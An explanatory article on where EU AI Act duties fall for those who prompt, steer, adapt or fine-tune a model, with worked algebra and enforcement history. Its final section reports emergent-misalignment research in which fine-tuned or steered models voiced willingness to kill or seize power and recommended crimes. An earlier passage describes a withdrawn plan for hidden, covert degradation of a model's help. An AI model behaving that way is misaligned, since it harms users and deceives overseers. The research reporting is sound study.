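# Running, configuring or modifying an AI model: where regulation draws the line

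## What an AI model is and why changing one has legal consequences

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a set of numbers, fixed by training, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Laws on AI generally give different duties to those who develop a model and those who use it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, takes this approach.

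The division between developers and users is easy to apply to a laboratory that spends months training a model or an office worker who types a question into a chatbot. It is harder to apply to someone who changes the behavior of a model that somebody else trained, either by writing standing instructions for it or by editing the numbers inside it. If the law counts that person as a developer, they owe documentation to a regulator and risk fines that an ordinary user does not face. Several techniques for changing a model resemble use in some respects and training in others, so it is often unclear whether the person counts as a developer.

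### How a language model works

A language model consists of stored numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for doing arithmetic with them. The recipe can fit into a few pages of computer code, while the parameters may number in the billions and fill many gigabytes.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the list through a stack of layers. At each layer it multiplies the incoming numbers by one group of parameters, the weights, and in many designs adds another group, the biases. In its simplest form the step is:

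y = Wx + b

Here x is the list of numbers coming in, W is the table of weights, b is the list of biases and y is the list of numbers going out. With a single incoming number of 4, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 1, the result is 3. A bias in this sense is a constant, unrelated to prejudice. Real layers contain other operations too, including one that uses the numbers for earlier tokens to update those for the current token, but most of the arithmetic has this form.

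The numbers x and y are activations. They exist only while the model processes an input, and they differ from one input to the next. The parameters W and b stay the same whatever the user types. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation to get the next one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable token. Running a trained model to obtain an output is called inference. It normally doesn't change the parameters, so the model file stays the same however many answers the model produces.

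A model's parameters begin as random numbers, and training gives them their values. The training program takes a passage of text, computes the model's prediction for each next token, measures the error, and works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would have reduced that error. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to more text. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a finished model with additional data, usually far less than was used in the original training, such as a few thousand customer questions paired with careful answers.

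Engineers measure the work involved in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for each parameter and each token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 10²³ FLOP. Inference needs only about two operations per parameter per token, so a 500-token answer from the same model takes around 10¹² FLOP, a hundred-billionth of the training compute. Fine-tuning all its parameters in one pass over 5,000 examples of 400 tokens each takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly an eight-millionth of the training compute. A change to a model can thus be training in every technical sense and still use very little compute compared with the original training.

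### The model and the system around it

A chatbot consists of a model's parameters, software to run the model, a screen to type into, and usually filters and a store of past messages. The AI Act calls the finished product an AI system and has separate rules for systems and for models. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* page), models are essential components of systems but become systems only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which are programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself. In its view, an agent typically contains a model and counts as a system because it has some form of interface.

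The Act defines "AI system" and one particular kind of model, but not AI models in general. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* uses the recital to roughly define a model as the essential part of a system that is not yet a system itself. This leaves room for dispute about where the model ends. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of Clearview AI, an American company that trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. When regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights, Clearview replied that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of numerical face descriptions. The company could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The paper attributes those outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case illustrates the ambiguity but doesn't show that it determined the outcomes.

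What a person can change in a model depends on how they access it. Many customers have access only through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model stays on the developer's computers, and the customer controls the input text and the settings the developer offers, such as temperature. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide which kinds of change to allow and can withdraw access.

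An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, change any parameter, add new ones, or alter the activations during a computation. The original developer has no technical means of seeing or reversing these changes. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act nevertheless treats both API access and direct download as ways of placing a model on the market.

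### Running, configuring and modifying

A bank might download an open-weight model to answer its customers' questions. An employee who asks the model to summarise a letter is running it. If the bank finds that the model recommends shares too readily, it can configure the model by writing a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every customer's message, that forbids recommending particular investments. This changes the chatbot's behaviour but not the model's parameters. If the bank instead trains the model further on thousands of cautious answers and saves the resulting parameters as a new file, it has modified the model in the ordinary meaning of the word.

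Some of the bank's other options don't fit any of these descriptions well. It can compute a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model towards caution, and have its software add the list to the activations at one layer each time the model runs. It can save the same list permanently as a bias at that layer. Or it can train an adapter, a small set of new parameters that works alongside the original ones, which stay fixed. The most common kind of adapter is called LoRA.

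Simple algebra shows why people disagree about such cases. If v is the steering vector, adding it at run time gives (Wx + b) + v, and saving it in the bias gives Wx + (b + v). The two sums are equal for every input, so the customer receives the same answers apart from tiny rounding differences, but only the second method changes the downloaded file. Somebody who defines modification as a change in the stored parameters must therefore treat the two versions differently. Somebody who looks at behaviour will treat them alike, but must then explain why a system prompt with much the same effect is only configuration. The adapter is difficult for a different reason, because the bank has trained something but every original parameter keeps its value.

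The distinction between model and system does not resolve this. A system prompt is clearly part of the system and a bias term is part of the model, but the code that adds a steering vector sits outside the parameter file and acts in the middle of the model's computation. Recital 97 acknowledges that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models" but gives no test for when a modified model counts as new.

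### Roles and duties under the AI Act

The Act assigns duties by role, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether free or paid. A provider of a system may instead put it into service, which includes supplying it for its own use. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

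One company can hold several roles at once. The bank is a deployer because it uses the chatbot professionally. It is also the provider of the chatbot system because it built the system and runs it under its own name. Under the Act, a company that integrates a model into a system in this way is also a downstream provider. The bank is the provider of the model inside the chatbot only if its change produced a new general-purpose model for which it is responsible.

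The Commission calls a company in this position a downstream modifier, a term that Article 3 does not define. Its guidance treats a modifier as a provider only in the exceptional case that the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. The bank could not avoid the question by keeping the altered model on its own servers. According to the Commission's answers to common questions about the guidance, placing a model on the market includes using it for internal processes that are essential for a service to third parties, and answering customers is very probably such a service.

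The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough criterion, which is that the model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and is able to generate text or speech, or to generate images or video from text. The Commission chose this compute figure because it is typical of models with one billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The criterion is only indicative, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

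The provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out:

- It must keep technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- It must give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.
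- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the provider may contest this, and the Commission can designate other models as having systemic risk. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. They must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it against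 theft.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its parameters, architecture and usage information public, are exempt from the first two duties in the list unless the model carries systemic risk. The maker of the model the bank downloaded may therefore owe the bank no documentation. But if the law counted the bank as the provider of a new model, and the bank kept that model to itself, it could not rely on the exemption. The Commission limits this burden by asking a modifier to document only its own changes and any new training data.

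Duties for high-risk systems, such as those that score credit applicants, are separate. The main ones start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them only took effect on 2 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct problems or reduce risks.

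It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and €300 million for a bank with a turnover of €10 billion. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate to the infringement. Withholding information or access to the model, or supplying misleading information, is itself a ground for a fine.

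The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked how laboratories prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

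The requests followed a series of security incidents at large AI laboratories, and the Commission's tone sharpened in the weeks afterwards. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen said the first requests concerned developers' own security and copyright practices, and she mentioned no questions about models that others had altered. The Commission could use the same powers over models against the bank only if the bank's change made it a provider.

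## What can be changed between writing a prompt and training a model

A company can change a model's behaviour at many points, from the final choice of each token to the stored parameters. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* ranks the main options by how far they customise the model. The scale runs from prompts and settings such as temperature, through document retrieval and then fine-tuning (including LoRA), to distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. It does not include steering vectors or edits to biases.

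### Settings, prompts and documents

At the end of the computation, the program divides every token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens are available, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being selected at a temperature of 1, an 88% chance at 0.5 and a 62% chance at 2. Changing the temperature means editing one number in a settings file and requires no data or training.

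A system prompt is ordinary text, and the model computes activations for its tokens as it does for any others. These activations affect later tokens through attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. Anyone who can send text to a model can write instructions for it without training it. A few worked examples in the prompt are often enough for the model to perform a new task, which researchers call in-context learning. The results depend heavily on the phrasing and on the order of the examples, as Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues note in *From Weights to Activations* (2026).

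Retrieval adds a search step before the model answers. A bank might keep its current fee tables in a database. When a customer asks about fees, a search program finds the relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The bank can change the answers by replacing a document, and the model stays the same. The bank needs documents and search software, but it doesn't have to train the model or have access to its parameters.

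### Soft prompts

The software converts each token into a list of numbers before the first layer. A soft prompt is a series of extra lists, supplied directly and placed before those for the customer's words. These lists don't have to correspond to real words, so a training program can adjust them to fit examples of the desired answers without changing any of the model's parameters. If each list has 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt 20 tokens long contains 81,920 numbers.

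A soft prompt therefore enters the model the same way text does, but it is produced by training, and nobody can read it as an instruction. Creating one requires access to the model's parameters, or a developer who offers the service. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) reported in *LoRA* that a closely related method, prefix tuning, was difficult to optimise and that it uses up part of the limited length of text a model can process.

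### Steering vectors

Steering changes a model's activations partway through the computation. It relies on the finding that models often represent a concept, such as a formal tone, as a direction among their activations. Moving the activations in that direction makes the text more formal, and moving them the other way makes it more casual. Researchers call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis. Ostermann and colleagues assume only that it is accurate enough, often enough, for steering to work, not that it holds for every concept or model.

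The simplest way to obtain a steering vector begins with pairs of contrasting texts, such as a formal and a casual reply to the same question. An engineer runs the model on all of them, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the average for the casual replies from the average for the formal ones. The result is the vector v. Each time the model runs, the software adds it to the activations h at that layer:

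h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a small value may have no effect and a large one can make the text incoherent. Activation steering needs example texts and some inference, but no training.

Other steering vectors come from training. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues inserted one vector at the end of every layer and kept the original weights fixed. They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, in this case correct answers to mathematics problems. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, this means training 131,072 numbers, equal to less than 0.002% of the model's parameter count. The term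 "steering vector" therefore covers vectors added to a model's activations whether or not they were trained.

API customers generally can't steer a model unless the developer gives them access to its activations.

The best-known public example of steering is Anthropic's 2024 change to its own model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic used a separate network to split the activations in the middle of the model into millions of features, each with a direction and a strength. One feature became active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture of it. Anthropic increased this feature's strength and let the public use the result for 24 hours. The model began to mention the bridge in its replies to most questions. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, distinguished the method from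 both a system prompt and traditional fine-tuning, and called it a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, described hidden measures to make the model less useful for developing rival frontier models. It listed prompt changes, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (a family of techniques that includes LoRA) as possible ways to do this. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) and later noted that Anthropic had withdrawn the policy after researchers protested. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company replaced the measures with a safeguard that passes such requests to a different model.

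The same document calls Fable 5 and another product, Claude Mythos 5, two "configurations" of one model because they have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic's usage is compatible with defining configuration by stored parameters alone, but it also shows that two configurations can be separate products with different names and customers.

### Why a fixed steering vector is equivalent to a bias

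As the earlier algebra showed, adding a fixed vector s to a layer's output for every token computes the same function as changing the layer's bias from b to b + s. A small example has two numbers coming in and two going out:

W = [[1, 0], [0, 2]]

x = (3, 1), b = (0, 0), s = (0.5, −1)

Multiplying x by the weights gives (3, 2). Software that adds s = (0.5, −1) at run time turns this into (3.5, 1). If an engineer instead stores s as the layer's bias, the layer computes the same result. For a second input, (1, 4), the weights give (1, 8) and both methods give (1.5, 7). Later layers receive the same numbers in either case.

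Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, also express steering as a change to the bias, and they fit it into a single formula with fine-tuning and LoRA:

y = (W + m₁ΔW)x + (b + m₂Δb)

ΔW and Δb are the changes to the weights and biases, and m₁ and m₂ set their strength. Fine-tuning a layer can change both W and b, standard LoRA changes only W, and steering changes only b. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, fine-tuning can alter about 67 million numbers, while a steering vector contains 8,192.

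The equivalence usually extends to steering between layers. Most language models keep a running total of activations, to which each layer adds its output. Adding s to the total just after a layer has the same effect as adding s to that layer's output, which a bias in the layer's last step can do.

Many recent models, including Meta's Llama family, have no biases in most of their layers. This is mathematically the same as having biases of zero, but the file contains no number to edit. To save a steering vector in such a model, an engineer has to add a new bias and change the model's description so that the software uses it. "Editing a bias" can thus mean adding parameters while leaving every original one intact, which is also how people describe an adapter.

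### Where the equivalence fails

The proof depends on the software adding the same vector for every token. Some engineers add it only for the tokens of the model's answer. A bias applies to every token, so saving the vector as a bias would also change the activations for the user's question and, through attention, possibly the answer.

Conditional steering breaks the equivalence in another way. Lee and colleagues use a second vector, c, which represents a type of input. At run time the software measures how closely the current activations match it, and adds the steering vector only if the match passes a threshold:

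h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv

Here proj_c h is the part of the activations that lies along c, and sim measures how closely that part matches the full activations in direction. If the similarity passes the threshold, f is 1; otherwise it is 0. Lee and colleagues used this method to build a rule that makes a model decline every question that is not about legal advice.

The earlier example shows why no bias can reproduce such a rule. Suppose the software adds s only when the layer's first output is greater than 2. The input (3, 1) still gives (3.5, 1), but the input (1, 4) now gives (1, 8) because nothing is added. A bias that is right for the first input would give (1.5, 7) for the second. Some newer, more selective methods vary the strength of the vector according to a trained detector's output, and *GAPS* (2026) introduces a method that decides separately for each generation step and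 each number in the activations whether to intervene.

Clamping fixes a feature at a chosen value whatever the input. If the software clamps the first output of the example layer to 5, it has to add 2 for the input (3, 1) and 4 for the input (1, 4), so no single bias can do both. An engineer could save the effect in this layer by replacing the first row of W with zeros and setting the first bias to 5, which changes weights as well as a bias. This is harder for features like those Anthropic studied, because its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, defines a feature's strength by a formula that replaces negative results with zero, which an ordinary table of weights can't do.

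No bias term could produce the same behaviour in these cases, but the behaviour doesn't have to come from software outside the model. An engineer could always build the condition or the clamp into the model's architecture as an extra operation.

### LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter adds two narrow tables of trained numbers, B and A, next to an existing table of weights W. The layer then computes

y = Wx + BAx

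The rank limits how complicated the change can be. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67,108,864 numbers. At a rank of 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Each contains 131,072 numbers, so the adapter adds 262,144, about 0.4% of the size of W.

Making an adapter requires example data and a training run. The numbers in B start at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. The training program then adjusts A and B to reduce the error on the examples, while W stays fixed. Anyone with the model's parameters and suitable hardware can do this, and so can customers of a fine-tuning service.

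With the same W as before, a rank-1 adapter might have A = (1, 0) as its single row and B = (0.5, −1) as its single column. For the input (3, 1), multiplying by A gives 3, and multiplying B by 3 gives (1.5, −3). The layer's output is (3, 2) + (1.5, −3) = (4.5, −1). For the input (1, 4), multiplying by A gives 1, so the adapter adds (0.5, −1) and the output is (1.5, 7). The adapter always adds a multiple of B, and the input determines which multiple. For this reason, Sinii and colleagues suggest viewing LoRA adapters as adaptive steering vectors.

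The owner of an adapter can keep it separate or merge it into the weights, because Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x. In the example,

W + BA = [[1.5, 0], [−1, 2]]

and multiplying (3, 1) by this table gives (4.5, −1), as before. A user who sees only the outputs cannot distinguish the two arrangements. The files are very different, however. A separate adapter leaves the original parameter file untouched and adds a small second file. Merging produces one full-sized file in which the values of W have changed and no adapter is visible. Hu and colleagues point out that the owner can undo the merger by subtracting BA and can then add a different adapter.

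The choice between keeping an adapter separate and merging it into the model is mostly practical. For OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A company could store 100 versions in about 354 gigabytes, including one copy of the original model, instead of 35 terabytes for 100 complete models. Separate adapters also make it easier to serve different versions to different customers at the same time. Merging avoids the extra multiplication, so the model runs as fast as the original. An older kind of adapter adds small layers that engineers can't merge this way, and in tests these slowed a version of GPT-2 by 2% to 30%.

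Adapters have also become products that people exchange. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) calls them "pluggable" and reviews ways of combining several in one model. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) reports that a growing number of ready-made adapters are publicly available. Someone can therefore add trained parameters to a model without doing any training.

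### Merging models and full fine-tuning

Model merging combines the parameters of two or more models that have the same architecture and usually the same ancestor. The simplest method averages them, so a weight that is 0.4 in one model and 0.8 in the other becomes 0.6. Another method subtracts the ancestor's parameters from those of each fine-tuned model and adds the differences to the ancestor. Anyone who has the files and enough memory can do this with simple arithmetic. Merging requires no new data or training, yet almost every parameter in the merged model may differ from those in the original models.

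Full fine-tuning can also change every parameter, but it requires examples and a training run. The examples may be answers written by people, or people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The training run produces a complete new set of parameters, as large as the original. For a large model, this takes much more memory than training an adapter, so full fine-tuning is mainly available to organisations with powerful hardware and customers of a fine-tuning service. Ostermann and colleagues describe fine-tuning as hard to reverse, although anyone who has kept the original file can go back to it.

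It might seem that full fine-tuning can do everything the smaller techniques can. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives a counterexample within a single layer. The layer adds its own contribution, W₂F(x), to the running total x:

y = x + W₂F(x)

Fine-tuning W₂ changes the second term and leaves x as it was. A more general kind of steering multiplies the whole sum by a table of numbers instead of adding a fixed vector, so it acts on both terms. For example, it can halve the sum, which fine-tuning W₂ cannot do unless F(x) contains the information needed to reconstruct x. This result applies to one layer, and fine-tuning a whole model might still produce similar behaviour. But the result does mean that the techniques can't be ranked so that each one can do everything the ones below it can.

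A change in weights can also be approximated by a change in activations. *First-Order Steering* (2026) presents a method for turning a weight change into a steering vector and gives mathematical limits on the error. The method is meant to combine several behaviours at run time. Merging weights already combines behaviours well, while steering has been less reliable. An engineer could train a change as an adapter, then use such a method to apply an approximation of it through steering.

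### Prompts as implicit changes to the weights

Even a prompt has a mathematical counterpart in the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider a table of weights W that receives the output of attention for one token. Without the prompt, the table receives a list of numbers a. With the prompt, it receives a + d, where d is the prompt's influence on this token, and it produces W(a + d). The model would produce the same result without the prompt if the weights were W + ΔW, where

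ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the list a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its numbers. Multiplying ΔW by a gives exactly Wd, the missing part. ΔW has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

With the W of the earlier examples, let a = (3, 1) and d = (0, 1). With the prompt, the layer computes W(3, 2) = (3, 4). Without the prompt, the formula changes the weights to

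W + ΔW = [[1, 0], [0.6, 2.2]]

and multiplying (3, 1) by these weights also gives (3, 4). The match breaks down for a different token. If a = (1, 4) and the prompt again adds (0, 1), the correct result is W(1, 5) = (1, 10), but the altered weights give (1, 9.4). The second token needs its own ΔW.

Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the computer never carries it out. They checked the mathematics on a 10-layer model trained to solve simple prediction problems, and the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. They also looked for a single fixed change that would approximate a prompt for all tokens. In a one-layer model, the approximation improved as they fitted it to more tokens, up to 100. This suggests that a company might one day convert a system prompt into a permanent edit of the weights, but experiments on such small models are weak evidence that this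 would work well for a commercial chatbot.

Prompting differs from steering in a way that matters for any legal argument based on equivalence. Editing one bias reproduces the effect of a fixed steering vector for every input. Reproducing the effect of a prompt generally requires a different weight change for each token, and none of these changes is made to the stored file. If mathematical equivalence to a weight change were enough to count as modification, everyone who typed a question into a chatbot would be modifying the model.

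Two further lines of research weaken the link between training and changing parameters. In the first, a developer trains a network to output an adapter's parameters. A user describes a task in words, and the network computes A and B much as a language model computes an answer. The user gets new parameters without collecting data or running any training. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* is an example of this approach.

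The second line of research changes parameters during inference. In test-time training, the program takes small training steps on the text it is processing, so some of the model's parameters differ from one passage to the next. The program may discard these changes when the conversation ends, so the stored file stays the same even though training took place. If the program keeps them, ordinary use gradually produces a different model.

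### Four ways for the bank to make its model more cautious

The bank from the earlier example wants its chatbot to explain investments without recommending particular ones. Suppose the bank has downloaded an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, the dimensions Lee and colleagues list for Llama 3.1. The bank can pursue its aim in four ways.

In the first version, an employee writes a system prompt: "Explain investment products in general terms. Do not recommend particular products, and suggest that the customer speak to a qualified adviser."

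For the second version, employees write 200 pairs of answers to customers' questions. In each pair, one answer is cautious and the other makes a confident recommendation. They run the model on both sets and take the difference between the average activations at layer 16, which gives a steering vector. They test several strengths and choose one, and the software then adds the vector at that strength to the layer's activations for every token. At two bytes per number, a common format, the vector takes up about 8 kilobytes.

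The third version uses the same vector at the same strength, but the bank saves it as a bias in the last step of layer 16. Llama 3.1 has no bias there, so the bank adds one. The bank then removes the steering code, because the model now adds the vector without it.

In the fourth version, the bank trains a LoRA adapter on 5,000 cautious answers. The adapter has a rank of 16 and attaches to two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of weights in each layer. It contains about 8.4 million numbers, roughly 0.1% of the model's size, and the bank keeps it in a separate file of about 17 megabytes.

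| Version | What the bank adds | Where it comes from | Downloaded parameter file | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Three instructions in plain text | An employee writes them | Unchanged | Delete the text |
| Steering vector at run time | 4,096 numbers, held by the software | Comparison of 200 pairs of answers, without training | Unchanged | Switch off the addition |
| Same vector saved as a bias | The same 4,096 numbers, held in the model | The same comparison | Gains a bias; all original values stay the same | Remove the bias |
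| LoRA adapter | 8.4 million numbers in a separate file | Training on 5,000 answers | Unchanged unless the bank merges the adapter | Detach the adapter, or subtract it if merged |

Only the second and third versions give every customer the same answers. On a particular question, the system prompt and the adapter may each produce a more or less cautious answer than the steering vector does.

These descriptions could change with the bank's engineering choices. If it steered the model only when a customer asked about investments, it could no longer save the vector as a simple bias. If it merged the adapter, the original values of 64 tables of weights would change, though customers would notice no difference. If it used the model through an API instead of downloading it, the system prompt might be the only one of the four versions it could use.

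## How far small changes alter what a model does

Several legal tests use the size of a change as a guide to its effect, and measure size by the number of altered parameters or the computing power spent. By either measure, the changes in the bank's four versions are tiny. The largest, the adapter, is about 0.1% of the model's size. But experiments published since 2025 show that size does not reliably predict effect, so a regulator cannot rely on it to dismiss all four versions without testing the chatbot. Some very small changes have altered a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the change, and two changes of the same size can have very different effects.

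### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks and found that its behaviour changed on other subjects too. The data set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Asked unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model sometimes wrote that it was willing to kill people or wanted to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one whose behaviour conflicts with the aims and values its developers intended.

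The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Betley and colleagues also trained a control version on secure code, and it did not become misaligned.

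In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison with four models, two from OpenAI and two from the Chinese Qwen family. They asked each version the same eight questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored how well aligned each answer was, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
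| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Costa and Vicente used the same training recipe for both versions of each model, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the content of the data. They fully fine-tuned the OpenAI models but gave the Qwen models LoRA adapters, which leave the original parameters intact. The adapters lowered the scores by 32 and 35 points, and full fine-tuning lowered them by 26 and 51. The models differ in other ways too, but there is no sign in these figures that using adapters made the change milder. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge on a 57-subject test, so a regulator who checked only for changes in capability would have missed the effect.

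Training on bad advice has the same effect. Wang and colleagues wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, and generated incorrect answers to them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad financial advice gave misaligned answers to 34.5% of prompts on other subjects. The rates for bad medical and sports advice were about 27%.

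The versions that Wang and colleagues trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. The bank's 5,000 cautious answers are much more like those correct answers than the incorrect ones, so these experiments give little reason to expect broad harm from its adapter. Researchers mostly chose data they expected to cause trouble. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people instead, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. These results don't give a failure rate for ordinary business fine-tuning, but the controls suggest that most small changes do not cause broad misalignment.

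Not every model reacts to bad data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two showed misalignment both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it once. The length of training also mattered. In one run, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps and showed no detectable misalignment. Misalignment then rose sharply, although the number of parameters in the model's adapter stayed the same throughout.

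The effects of small changes are also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or cut-off. Standard questions can also miss misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless data appeared aligned in ordinary tests but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding. They did so more often when they had been trained on a larger amount of insecure code.

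Cheap changes can also weaken a model's safeguards against harmful requests, sometimes even when the training data are harmless. This effect is distinct from emergent misalignment.

### Very small adapters and single vectors

Later experiments reproduced emergent misalignment with much smaller changes. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) attached a single rank-1 LoRA adapter to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained the adapter on risky financial advice. They then asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training began.

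Rao and colleagues then trained the same adapter on safe financial advice. Misalignment fell after only 40 examples, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With answers of similar length, risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. Answer length, an incidental feature of the data, had therefore changed the result, although the adapter stayed the same size.

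Steering can produce similar behaviour without changing any parameters. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, much as Anthropic did for its Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. One feature corresponded to a "toxic persona", and adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned. Subtracting it from the activations of misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports the same in open-weight models. Steering one feature caused misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering in the other direction returned misaligned models almost to normal.

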